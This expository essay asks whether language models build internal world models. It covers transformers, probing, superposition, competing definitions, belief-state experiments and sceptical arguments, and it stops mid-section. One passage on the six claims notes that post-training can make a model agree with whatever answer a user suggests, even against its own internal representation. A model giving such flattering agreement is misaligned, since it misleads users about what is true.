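# How language models draw on what they learned in training when they answer a request

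## The picture, and how a language model produces an answer

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. The network is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, which developers set by training it on an enormous amount of writing. ChatGPT and Claude are assistants built on such models. Unless an assistant is connected to a search engine or a database, it computes its answers using only the network.

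In one common picture of that arithmetic, training on text builds an internal model of the world, and the network uses this model when it answers a request. This picture contains at least six separate claims, any of which could be true while another is false. Stating them requires defining some terms first.

### From a request to an answer

When a user asks "What is the currency of the country where Kilimanjaro stands?", software first cuts the question into tokens, which are chunks of text that may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, puts a typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Most common words are single tokens, while a rarer name like Kilimanjaro may be split into several. The network receives an ID number for each token and never the letters, which is why models until recently miscounted the r's in "strawberry".

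Each ID selects a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. From these vectors the network computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary: how likely is this one to come next? The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Multiplying the successive predictions gives a probability for a whole text, as Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, explains. For a text of just three tokens, A, B and C, the product is as follows, with the upright bar meaning "given":

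$$P(ABC) = P(A) \cdot P(B \mid A) \cdot P(C \mid AB).$$

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers run the network on existing text, compare its prediction with the token that follows, and slightly change the parameters (the network's adjustable numbers, also called weights) to make that token more probable. They repeat this over trillions of tokens. Dolma, a fully public corpus, has three trillion tokens, about 85% of them from a crawl of the web. Nobody marks which sentences are facts, so a line from an encyclopedia and a line from a forum joke go through the same procedure.

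The result is a predictor of documents. Given the Kilimanjaro question, it might well continue with a second quiz question, since questions on the web often come in lists. Post-training, a later stage that uses examples and rewards, turns the predictor into an assistant that answers. Sutskever probably overstated the division between the two stages when he said, in a conversation transcribed as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), that pretraining supplies the knowledge and the second stage only communicates what behaviour people want. Zhu describes later work in which training on records of interaction improved a model's predictions of the results of actions.

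Inside the network, the request passes through a transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer is a stack of layers. At every position in the text it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a stream of 4,096 numbers per position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of layer $\ell$ as two additions:

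$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Attn stands for attention. At each position, attention compares a "query" vector with "key" vectors from that position and the earlier ones, converts the matches into weights, and brings in a weighted mix of information from those positions. In a standard transformer, only attention moves information from one position to another, and *Sightline* (2026) uses this fact to trace which inputs fed which outputs. MLP stands for "multi-layer perceptron", the feed-forward layer, which transforms the information at each position separately. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) pictures the residual stream as running vertically, up through the layers, and attention as running horizontally, along the text.

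Each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so only the last one has access to the entire request. The network converts the final vector at that position into scores for the next token. In a simplified account, feed-forward layers at the last token of "Kilimanjaro" add information equivalent to "in Tanzania", attention carries it to the last position, and layers there combine it with "currency" to make "Tanzanian shilling" probable. Real networks may or may not work like this.

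Many models now write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. They generate this reasoning the same way they generate the answer, by predicting one token at a time. Once the model has written "Kilimanjaro is in Tanzania", those words are part of the text, and attention can draw on them when the network predicts the next token.

A language model has two sources of information, its weights and its context. The weights hold what training left in them and, in ordinary use, don't change between requests. Barolo notes that GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with training data that stopped in September 2024, so that data could not have put anything from the months between into its weights. The context is the text the model is given for the current request, including the request itself, the earlier conversation, any documents or search results, and whatever the model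 has written so far. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Agentic Large Language Models* between learning during training and learning at inference time, when someone queries the model. If a search tool has just added a page on Tanzania's economy to the context, a correct answer about the shilling is not evidence of what pretraining put in the weights.

### Reading and editing the network's activity

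Researchers have two basic tools for finding out what a network represents. One is a probe, a simple classifier or regression that they train to predict a chosen fact from the network's internal activity. To look for countries, they would run the network on many sentences about mountains and cities, save the residual-stream vector $h$ from one layer for each sentence, label it with the right country, and fit a formula such as $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, where $W$ and $b$ are the probe's own parameters and $g$ turns the result into a choice of country. If the probe then picks the right country for places outside its training set, the vectors carry that information. The network may not use it, however, because activity can contain leftovers that no later layer uses, as Barez and colleagues point out.

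In an intervention, researchers edit that activity in the middle of a run to see whether the output changes as predicted. They might delete the direction that a probe has found, or replace it with its counterpart from another run. Suppose part of the vector in a run on Mount Fuji seems to represent the country, and researchers use it to replace the same part in the Kilimanjaro run. If the answer becomes the yen, the network was using that part. A deletion that changes nothing is harder to interpret, because the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

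Both tools have to deal with features that may overlap. Researchers often treat a feature, such as "this is in Tanzania" or "this is French", as a direction in the space of possible vectors. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and a network plausibly needs far more features than that. Superposition is the idea that the network represents them all by letting their directions overlap.

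*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives a small example in which three colours are represented in two dimensions. Red, green and blue are arrows of length one in a plane, 120 degrees apart. With only red switched on, a reading along the red arrow gives 1 and a reading along the green arrow gives −0.5, which is interference. A readout that sets negative values to zero removes the interference and recovers red exactly. With red and green both on, each reads 0.5. With all three on, the arrows cancel and every reading is 0, so the information is lost. The scheme therefore works as long as few features are active at once, which is likely in text, since a passage about Kilimanjaro rarely concerns violin strings as well.

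How well features can be recovered depends a good deal on the kind of readout. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, consider two features that share a single dimension. As the features become rarer, a readout that zeroes out negatives recovers both almost perfectly, while every purely linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. The small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) learned to pack features this way. For large language models, Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis. It would explain why single neurons in these models often respond to several unrelated things, but so could other causes.

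### Where the idea came from

The picture predates computers that could test it. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) proposed that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head and tries out actions on it before committing to them. Craik used "model" to mean a physical system with a similar "relation-structure" to the process it imitates. The example was Kelvin's tide predictor, whose pulleys and levers look nothing like the sea but add up oscillations so that the sum follows the water level at a given place. Prediction then involves translating the outside process into symbols, working on the symbols, and translating the result back. Craik conceded that any such model is an analogy and must break down somewhere.

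Early AI researchers built such models by hand. SHRDLU, a program of the late 1960s, answered questions about a table of toy blocks, but hand-made models did not scale to messier settings. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* recounts that the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them by the late 1980s. Learned models appeared soon after. In *Planning with an Adaptive World Model*, Thrun, Möller and Linden (1990) had a network build a model of an unknown environment by interacting with it, then used that model to plan actions. Schmidhuber proposed a related design the same year, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the best-known modern version as a direct revival of his design.

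That version comes from Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*. For a car-racing game, they recorded 10,000 runs of random driving, trained one network to compress each video frame into 32 numbers, and trained a second to predict how those numbers would change. A controller with 867 parameters then learned to steer. It averaged 632 points when given only the compressed frames and 906 when also given the predictor's internal state, above the 900 required to solve the game. In a second game, in which the player dodges fireballs, they trained the controller entirely inside the predictor's simulated version, and it then succeeded in the real game.

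In that system the world model is a separate component that its designers built and trained to predict the environment. Nobody builds such a component into a language model, so there "world model" refers to structure that researchers infer from the network's behaviour and activity. In an early example, *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) found that networks trained on text alone represented the entities in a simple story and updated those representations as the entities' states changed, approximately and with errors. By 2023 the strong version of the idea was in wide circulation. NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) quotes Sutskever describing text as "a projection of the world", and on this view a network that predicts text well must learn something about the process that produced it.

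Zhu grants that this can happen and adds that a model can predict plausible sequences without accurately learning what actions lead to. Quanta Magazine goes further and favours a rival account in which models acquire "bags of heuristics", collections of narrow rules that give the right outputs on some inputs without tracking the underlying facts.

### Six claims in one picture

People use "world model" in several incompatible senses. Here it means internal structure in a network that corresponds to states and regularities of some part of the world and that shapes the network's output. The full picture then comes to this:

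1. Training builds internal structure that mirrors parts of the world. Something in the network ties Kilimanjaro to Tanzania and Tanzania to its shilling, as the world does.
2. That structure causes outputs. Alter the tie to Tanzania, and the answer changes.
3. The structure is coherent across contexts. Kilimanjaro is in Tanzania whether the question concerns money, visas or rainfall.
4. A request can retrieve the relevant part. This wording of the question is enough to bring out the mountain's location.
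5. The network can combine parts to answer new questions. It gets from mountain to country to currency even if no training document made the connection.
6. The answer reports what the network represents. "The Tanzanian shilling" appears because that is what the internal structure holds.

Claims 1 and 2 together mean that a language model has a world model in the sense just given. The other four claims are about how good that world model is and how much of it reaches the reader.

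Suppose the model answers "the Tanzanian shilling". The answer is correct, but any one of the six claims could still be false. For example, a quiz site may have carried this exact question, and if the training data included enough copies of the page, the network could have learned to reproduce the answer without containing anything that corresponds to countries or money. Claim 1 would then be false.

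The structure may also exist but go unused (claim 2). For example, a probe may find "Tanzania" in the residual stream while the output comes from a heuristic that produces "shilling" from an East African place name plus the word "currency", then adds the adjective that most often accompanies Kilimanjaro. This heuristic would work fairly well, since Kenya and Uganda also have shillings. An inert representation is one that a probe can read but that plays no causal part in the response at hand.

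Detecting a failure of coherence (claim 3) would take more than one question. Kilimanjaro is close to the Kenyan border, so a network could easily place it in Tanzania when the topic is money and in Kenya when the topic is safaris.

Retrieval (claim 4) can fail unnoticed if the context supplies the missing fact. The weights may hold the mountain's location but the wording of the request may fail to bring it out, and the model can still answer correctly because the user mentioned a flight to Dar es Salaam three messages earlier. Combination (claim 5) can also be bypassed. A climbing guide that advises tipping porters in Tanzanian shillings links the mountain directly to the currency, and a network that has stored this link needs only one step where the question seems to require two. Asking about an obscure hill in the same district would reveal the difference, because no guidebook would have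 supplied a direct link.

The last failure concerns the report itself (claim 6). Because post-training has rewarded agreement, a model asked "It's the Tanzanian shilling, isn't it?" would agree even if the network's own activity favoured the Kenyan shilling, and it would also agree if the user suggested the franc.

A wrong answer such as "the Kenyan shilling" is just as ambiguous. It could come from a false association in the weights, from a correct one that the question's wording didn't retrieve, or from a suggestion by the user. To tell these apart, researchers have to reword the question, ask about a different mountain, control what is in the context, or edit the network's activity while it runs.

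## What counts as having a world model

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Mitchell quotes three definitions of a world model from the AI literature and adds a more formal one from reinforcement learning. The main disagreements are over whether a world model has to predict the effects of actions and whether anything has to use it.

### Predicting the next state

Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which an agent learns by acting and collecting rewards. There, a world model is a function that takes the current state of the environment, $s_t$, and an action, $a_t$, and gives the next state, or a probability for each state that might follow:

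$$(s_t, a_t) \longmapsto P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

An agent with such a function can practise inside it, as Ha and Schmidhuber's controller did for the fireball game. A language model can also serve as this function. *From Word to World* (2026) treats language modelling in text-based environments as predicting the next state, and reports that GPT-4o did 5.5% better on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, when it used such a model to check its actions.

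On this definition, any mechanism that gets the next state right counts as a world model. Marcus's *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* sets a stricter standard. A physics engine or a video game explicitly tracks a set of entities, with their locations and motions, and Marcus objects that language models try to do without such explicit tracking. Their design almost guarantees that they fail this standard. Training may still have produced something that serves the same function, and most of the dispute is about whether it has.

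### Reading the state off the network

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, make nearly the opposite choice. They leave actions out and define a world model by what is inside the network. Let $w$ be a state of the world and $\alpha$ the process that turns it into input, such as people writing about it. Cut the network at some layer, and call everything before the cut $f_1$ and everything after it $f_2$. The network contains a world model if there is a simplified picture of the world, given by a function $\varphi$, that another function $g$ can read off the activity at the cut:

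$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w).$$

In the Kilimanjaro example, $\varphi$ maps the mountain to its country and $g$ is the probe that finds "Tanzania". Both functions have to be simple (for $g$, this often means linear). Otherwise every network would qualify, because one could pick any $g$ and call its output a picture of the world. The equation only has to hold approximately.

Li and colleagues then add two conditions to exclude uninteresting cases. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function could recover the same information directly from the input, and "emergent" only if no simple function could recover it from the output. The second condition excludes, for example, a network trained to label reviews as positive or negative, because the reviewer's mood can be recovered from the label.

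A world model is "causal" if some aspect of the output depends on it. An example comes from Radford and colleagues, who in 2017 trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found one neuron that tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote positive text when they fixed that neuron at one and negative text when they fixed it at zero. The neuron didn't determine which character came next, so it was a causal model only of the writer's mood.

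The condition about learning is harder to meet than it looks, because counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear map of geography. When a linear probe recovers latitudes from a language model's activity, it may therefore be detecting structure that was already in the data.

A system can meet either this definition or the reinforcement-learning one without meeting the other. A network that represents where things are now but cannot predict what an action would change meets only Li and colleagues' definition. They also point out that Ha and Schmidhuber's system need not meet it.

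### Maps, orreries and simulators

Another approach is to treat having a world model as a matter of degree. Andreas (2024), in *Language Models as World Models*, ranks models by which questions a user can answer with them and how much work the user has to do.

A map of the solar system shows how much farther Saturn is from the sun than Mercury, although nobody wrote that answer down. It can't show where the planets will be in three weeks. An orrery, a clockwork solar system with a crank, can show that and also give the date of the next eclipse. But its gears fix the orbits, so you would have to take it apart to find out what would happen if Earth and Mars swapped places. A simulator that computes the gravitational forces can work that out, but it needs far more computation and takes more work to set up.

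Andreas puts language models somewhere between maps and orreries during ordinary text generation, and perhaps higher when they write out intermediate steps. Andreas wrote this in August 2024, just before the first widely used models trained to reason at length came out. One reason for the placement was an experiment in which researchers edited a network's activity so that it represented Sundar Pichai as running Apple instead of Google, but its representation of Google did not change to match. Andreas compares the edit to tearing a piece out of a map, pasting it elsewhere and expecting the rest to stay consistent.

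### Correspondence and exploitation

Philosophers of mind have worked on a similar problem for decades, mostly in animals. In Nicholas Shea's account, an internal structure represents part of the world if it meets two conditions. The first is structural correspondence, which means that one can pair internal states with outside things so that the relations among the states preserve relations among the things. In a rat's hippocampus, for example, cells that stand for adjacent places tend to excite each other strongly.

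Correspondence is easy to find, however, because with enough parts to choose from, some pairing will mirror almost anything. The second condition is therefore exploitation, which requires the system to use the correspondence in a way that explains its success at some task. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) divides this condition into two questions.

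One condition is causal sensitivity, which means that later processing responds to the internal relations. Slight differences in colour between neurons might happen to mirror something outside the brain, but no process in the brain responds to the colour of neurons. The other condition is success relevance, which means that the system does better at its task when the internal relations correspond more closely to those outside. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might, by chance, mirror distances among asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain responded to the distances between its activity patterns, the asteroids would not help to explain how the frog catches flies.

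Yildirim and Paul (2024), in *From Task Structures to World Models*, include both conditions when they define a world model as "structure-preserving, behaviorally efficacious representations" of things and processes in the real world, in a form efficient enough to support behaviour. They credit language models with something more modest, instrumental knowledge. *Can LLMs Acquire Human-Like World Models?* (2026) illustrates this with a child who can use a remote control to get what she wants without knowing what is inside it. A language model might likewise know how to use language for a task without having a model of what the language is about.

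Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, start from the same definition and call it minimalist. They note that one could also require the representations to respect the constraints of the whole domain, and require the system to be able to run them "offline", trying out possible futures before it acts. A network could meet the minimalist definition and fail both of these stricter requirements.

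### Correlations in text, beliefs and understanding

Exploitation also helps distinguish a model of the world from a model of writing about the world. Text about countries partly mirrors the countries in structure, so a network's activity could match real geography only because it matches the text. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A network that still answers "Warsaw" is then wrong about Poland but right about what people write. Williams argues that which standard applies depends on training, because pretraining rewards probable text, while post-training on human ratings can reward answers for being true.

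To find out which structure a network relies on, researchers could look at cases where patterns in text differ from facts about the world. For example, "Australia" probably appears with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra", although Canberra is the capital. Williams proposes adjusting the network's activity towards the real pattern of countries and capitals, then towards the pattern of words that occur together, and comparing how much each change helps. In 2023, Chen and colleagues pushed activity away from a city's true coordinates, and the networks got worse at naming its country. They did not run the matching test on word patterns, so their result does not rule out that the networks rely on those patterns instead.

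Having a world model is different from having beliefs. Millière and Buckner report four conditions that Herrmann and Levinstein set for a belief-like state in a network: it should track the truth, cohere with other such states, be decodable by the same method across different subjects, and guide the output. A good model of East African geography could fail the third condition if decoding it required a separate probe. A network could also use a correct model of geography to write dialogue for a character who gets every capital wrong. The dialogue would depend on the model, but we wouldn't take it as evidence of what the network believes.

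Understanding requires more than a world model. Kelvin's tide predictor corresponds to the rise and fall of the sea, and people relied on its results, but nothing in it represents gravity. *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2026) argues from cases in the philosophy of science that a world model may fall short of human understanding. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) argues that each output of a language model comes from many parallel mechanisms of uneven quality, and that a crude one can override a sound one. It therefore proposes attributing understanding only where the network reliably recruits sound mechanisms and those mechanisms control the output. A doctor deciding whether to trust a diagnosis needs to know whether this holds in the case at hand, because the network can contain a good model of the disease without that model controlling the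 output.

### Four hard cases

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up each exchange in a table of all possible exchanges. Nobody could build it, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ strings of a hundred tokens, and even the small fraction that make sense would be far too many to store. Millière and Buckner point out that language models are not such tables, since they produce text that was not in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. The table is still useful for testing definitions of a world model.

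Under any definition based on behaviour alone, the table has a world model, because it predicts the next state as well as the best simulator does. *Can LLMs Acquire Human-Like World Models?* argues that similar behaviour in similar environments points to similar internal models, which would imply that the table has a human world model. Li and colleagues, by contrast, deny that a program that plays back tic-tac-toe positions from a table has a model of the game. The exploitation condition excludes Block's table too, because changing the entry for Kilimanjaro's currency leaves every other entry about Tanzania unchanged.

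The table would rank above the simulator in Andreas's ranking if we judged them only by the range of questions they answer. It ranks last if we count the answers that somebody had to work out in advance, which seems the right thing to count. Counting them also makes the difference between a table and a model gradual, since a network could store some of its answers and derive the rest.

Suppose someone locks an orrery in a cupboard and nobody consults it again. Its gears still mirror the planets, and it keeps its place in Andreas's ranking, because the ranking concerns what a user could find out. But nobody is using that correspondence to predict anything. Mitchell asks who the user would be when the model is inside a brain or a machine. In a transformer, the natural candidates are the later layers. They may use a structure for one request and not for the next, so whether the network uses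 its model has to be asked about a particular response.

Li and colleagues describe a network whose activity has two parts. The first part encodes the state of the world, but the rest of the network reads only the second. A probe would recover the state, and the network would meet their basic definition of a world model but not their causal condition. The orrery becomes useful again once someone opens the cupboard, but this network would need new connections before it could use what it encodes. A successful probe cannot show whether an encoding is merely unused or cannot be used without such changes.

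The last case is a network that has the streets of Nairobi right and those of every other city wrong. Li and colleagues would call this a "local" world model, and they suspect that local models are the most anyone will find in a general-purpose system. The network would score 1% on a test of a hundred cities and 100% on a test of Nairobi alone. Both scores are accurate, but neither shows where the wrong answers come from. The network might have a false street plan of Mombasa, or none at all. To find out which, Millière and Buckner suggest checking whether the internal state is wrong in the same way as the answer, then correcting the state and seeing whether the answer improves. If it does, the network had an inaccurate model of Mombasa.

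No single threshold sorts all four cases sensibly. Networks can differ in how much of the world they represent, how accurately they represent it, how wide a range of questions their models support, and how much their output depends on those models. Li and colleagues allow for this when they say that a network that only approximately meets their definition may combine a world model with assorted heuristics.

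### From having a model to modelling

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, conclude that instead of asking whether a network has a world model, researchers should ask which structures it has learned, which mechanisms use those structures, and under what conditions the mechanisms work together reliably. "A model is something a system *has*; modeling is something it *does*", they write, and a system often does it in several ways at once, with uneven success. They reached this view by studying a transformer trained on taxi routes, which had an accurate internal map but navigated unreliably.

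One objection is that this makes the claim too easy to satisfy. Almost any trained network models something to some extent, and a defender can explain away each failure as poor use of a good model. The blog post *LLMs aren’t world models* (2025) questions whether anyone can prove that there is something a language model with a trillion weights does not model. If a sceptic asks whether a network has a world model, the answer could be no, but asking how it models the world seems to assume that it does.

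Beckmann and colleagues partly answer the objection, because they keep the tests of correspondence and exploitation, and a network can fail their measurements. They could reliably read 99.6% of street intersections from the activity of their main network, but only 12.7% from that of a smaller one trained on shortest routes. The objection is harder to answer for ordinary language models, because most of what people write about has no equivalent of Manhattan's known street plan to check the activity against, and a researcher who searches long enough will find some structure that matches something. The claim that a network has a world model becomes testable again if the researcher says beforehand which part of the world the network is supposed to model, which outputs should depend on that model, and what result would count against the claim.

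## Why learning to predict text might build a world model, and why it might not

Pretraining adjusts a network to make the next token of its training text more probable, and nothing in the procedure mentions mountains or currencies. The argument that it builds a model of them anyway has four premises:

1. Training lowers the network's prediction error.
2. The lowest error requires the network to tell apart any two pasts that have different futures. A "past" is the text so far, and its "future" is the set of probabilities for everything that might follow.
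3. Those distinctions track states of whatever produced the text.
4. Training finds networks that encode the distinctions compactly.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute. The error at each position is $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. The average error is lowest when the network's probabilities match the real ones. But training can lower the error without reaching the minimum. Learning a fact that affects one token in ten billion hardly changes the average, so the argument gives more reason to expect a network to learn Tanzania's currency than the height of an obscure Tanzanian hill.

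### Guessing which coin

A small case shows how the middle premises work. Suppose the training text consists of records of coin tosses. Before each record, someone picked one of two coins at random, a fair one or one that lands heads 80% of the time, and the record doesn't mention which. After heads, heads, tails, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the coin is the biased one:

$$P(\text{biased} \mid HHT) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.128}{0.253} \approx 0.506.$$

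The probability of another head is then $0.506 \times 0.8 + 0.494 \times 0.5 \approx 0.65$, almost the same as before the first toss, because the evidence nearly cancels out. After three heads it would be 0.74, and after three tails 0.52. A network that answered 0.65 every time would be right on average, but its error would be higher than that of a network that used the tosses to update an estimate of the coin's bias.

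The order of the tosses doesn't matter. Each head multiplies the odds on the biased coin by 1.6 and each tail multiplies them by 0.4, so heads-heads-tails and tails-heads-heads lead to the same belief and the same predictions about later tosses. After 20 tosses there are more than a million possible records but only 21 possible beliefs. A table with an entry for every record would predict just as well as a running belief but would take far more memory, which is why the argument needs premise 4.

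One could object that the belief is only a summary of the text. The network has to compute any belief from the text, since it receives nothing else, but here counting heads and tails is enough to recover the odds. Li and colleagues would not call this a learned world model, because their definition excludes anything that can be read as easily from the input as from the network. A better test needs a source whose hidden state is harder to work out.

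### Belief states inside transformers

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) used hidden Markov models, which move at random among hidden states and emit a token at each step. One example repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit that is either 0 or 1. In this sequence, two different pasts can give the same odds for the next token but different odds for the one after it. A reader who joins partway through and sees "01" knows that the next digit is random and the one after it is 0. If the reader sees "10" instead, the next digit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the one after it has only a 25% chance of being 0.

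A network that has only a running memory must store this difference immediately or lose it. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens, so the mathematical result about running memories doesn't directly apply to it. Shai and colleagues therefore had to test whether transformers represent such pasts differently.

The researchers first trained a small transformer on token sequences from a source with three hidden states and three tokens. For every input, they calculated the ideal belief, meaning the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. These beliefs form a fractal when plotted in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one hidden state. A linear probe on the network's 64-number residual stream recovered the same fractal, even when the researchers fitted it on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief went with which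 input, the probe's predictions collapsed to the centre of the triangle, which suggests that fitting the probe did not create the fractal.

The second source emitted two random bits and then a third that depended on whether the first two differed. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. A network that kept only what it needed to predict the next token would have merged those states. In this network, however, the distances between internal representations closely followed the distances between ideal beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is a perfect fit), and followed differences in next-token prediction much less closely ($R^2 = 0.31$). The whole pattern appeared only when the researchers pooled the residual stream from all layers.

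These sources had at most five hidden states and three tokens. The researchers read the network's activity without editing it, so the result supports the claim that the structure exists but leaves open whether the network uses it. The task also doesn't require the structure to be linearly readable. Someone has since built a transformer by hand that predicts the three-bit source perfectly, although no linear probe can read the beliefs from it. We know only from experiments that training produces a linearly readable version.

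Shai and colleagues had not tested whether the network updates its beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*. They found that attention heads carry out a partial version of the rule, limited because attention handles positions in parallel.

Real text is a much harder case because nobody knows its hidden states. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) therefore added a known hidden state to generated text. While an existing language model wrote 400,000 short documents, Jerpelea pushed its activity along one of eight unrelated directions at each token. The active direction changed about every 20 tokens, always to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters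 on the documents alone. A linear probe recovered the ideal belief about the active direction with an $R^2$ of 0.49.

A control transformer, trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, reached 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the probe's score on the first transformer could therefore come from recognising the kind of text at that point in the document, and only the remaining 0.08 or so from learning which direction tends to follow which. The gap between the two transformers vanished on the part of each document before the first change, where information about the ring cannot help. This fits Jerpelea's explanation of the gap, but the effect is small.

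Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, tested a ready-made language model, Llama 3.2, by giving it long lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve. After roughly a hundred numbers, the model's predictions matched the curve's centre and spread, and its activity lay on a curved surface where position corresponded to those two quantities. When the centre jumped from 300 to 700 mid-list, its predictions moved to the new centre quickly but stayed too spread out for about 300 tokens, as one would expect of a reader unsure what had happened.

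Sarfati and colleagues also changed the model's activity directly. When they pushed it in a straight line from the "300" region towards "700", the predictions moved but became far too spread out. Moving it along the curved surface kept the spread closer to what it should be. The belief therefore affects the output, and an edit that ignores its shape changes more than intended. But the model inferred everything in this experiment from the prompt, so the experiment reveals little about facts that pretraining stored in the weights.

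### Whether text carries enough of the world

Premise 3 has attracted the most objections. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) define meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to convey, which concern things outside language. A system trained on text alone receives only the expressions. Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets.

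Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with a thought experiment. Two English speakers stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable, which a highly intelligent octopus taps. The octopus learns to predict one islander's replies, then cuts the cable and answers in that islander's place. It can manage small talk. When the other islander sends plans for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, it sends a reply that suited similar messages, "Cool idea, great job!" But when a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the bear problem.

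As a forecast of what text-trained systems would say, the octopus argument has held up poorly, since current assistants answer such questions sensibly. The octopus had also overheard only two people chatting, while a language model trains on wilderness manuals and engineering textbooks. Bender and Koller could answer that a system trained on manuals can give good advice without knowing what a stick is.

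Much of their argument is compatible with premise 3, however. A network could mirror the geography of East Africa in detail and still lack meaning in their sense, if it had no access to what speakers intend. But their remark that the octopus could not pick out a coconut from a set of objects does threaten the premise, because it suggests that the octopus's distinctions may concern only words.

From the records of coin tosses alone, a network can learn that they come from two kinds of source, one of which favours heads four to one, but not that a coin is a metal disc. Bender and Koller call language a "projection" of communicative intents, much as Sutskever calls text a projection of the world, and the dispute is over how much a learner can infer from the projection about what produced it. The coin example suggests that a learner can recover structure that affects the text without being able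 to identify the things that have that structure.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, describe a language model as a system that haphazardly stitches together sequences of words from its training data according to how probably they combine, "without any reference to meaning". They argue that its text is not grounded in "any model of the world" because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. This may show that a model has no communicative intent, but not that it has no representation of what the text describes. In Shai and colleagues' experiments, networks trained only on tokens came to represent the hidden state of the source that generated them.

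Millière and Buckner describe a more general mistake, the "redescription fallacy", of inferring that because a system was trained to predict tokens, it can do nothing else. Training selects for any internal machinery that lowers the prediction error, but the objective doesn't specify what that machinery is. Chat assistants are also trained on other objectives during post-training.

The sceptics also had experimental evidence. Bender and Koller cite a 2019 test in which BERT, an early transformer, did surprisingly well at judging arguments. Its score fell to chance once researchers added negated versions of the items, so that the telltale words it had relied on no longer indicated the answer. On that task, at least, the network had lowered its error without learning the distinction the task was meant to test. In terms of the four premises, the telltale words predicted the right answer often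 enough that training did not push the network to learn more.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun objects that text captures too little of the world. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* quotes LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning as writing that a system trained only on language "will never approximate human intelligence", however long it is trained. People rarely write down how far a full cup can tip before it spills, because every reader already knows. If a state of the world never affects what anyone writes, representing it doesn't help a network predict text.

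*Can LLMs Acquire Human-Like World Models?* argues that text is still indirectly grounded, though partially and imperfectly, because the people who write it perceive and act in the world and mostly try to describe it truthfully. People also learn much from reading that they never check for themselves, although they interpret it using a model of the world they built through experience.

LeCun's point seems right as a limit on premise 3, but it doesn't refute the premise. The amount that text leaves out depends on the subject. The written record of a chess game contains nearly everything about a position that matters for the next move, while the feel of volcanic rock underfoot mostly isn't in print. A model built from text should therefore be good in some areas and sketchy in others. In a 2022 survey that Mitchell reports, taken when this debate was at its height, specialists in language processing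 split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### The same picture with different insides

Even if text contains enough information to build a world model, training might store it badly. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) make this case in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* with two networks that draw the same skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so running it on every pixel produces the whole picture. Researchers can also plot each neuron's output at every pixel as a picture.

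The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing their favourites from a set of 15, with no target in mind. Kumar and colleagues trained the second network, which had the same architecture but started from random weights, to reproduce the first network's picture of a skull. They used gradient descent, the method of small corrections that also trains language models, and the resulting picture looks identical to the original.

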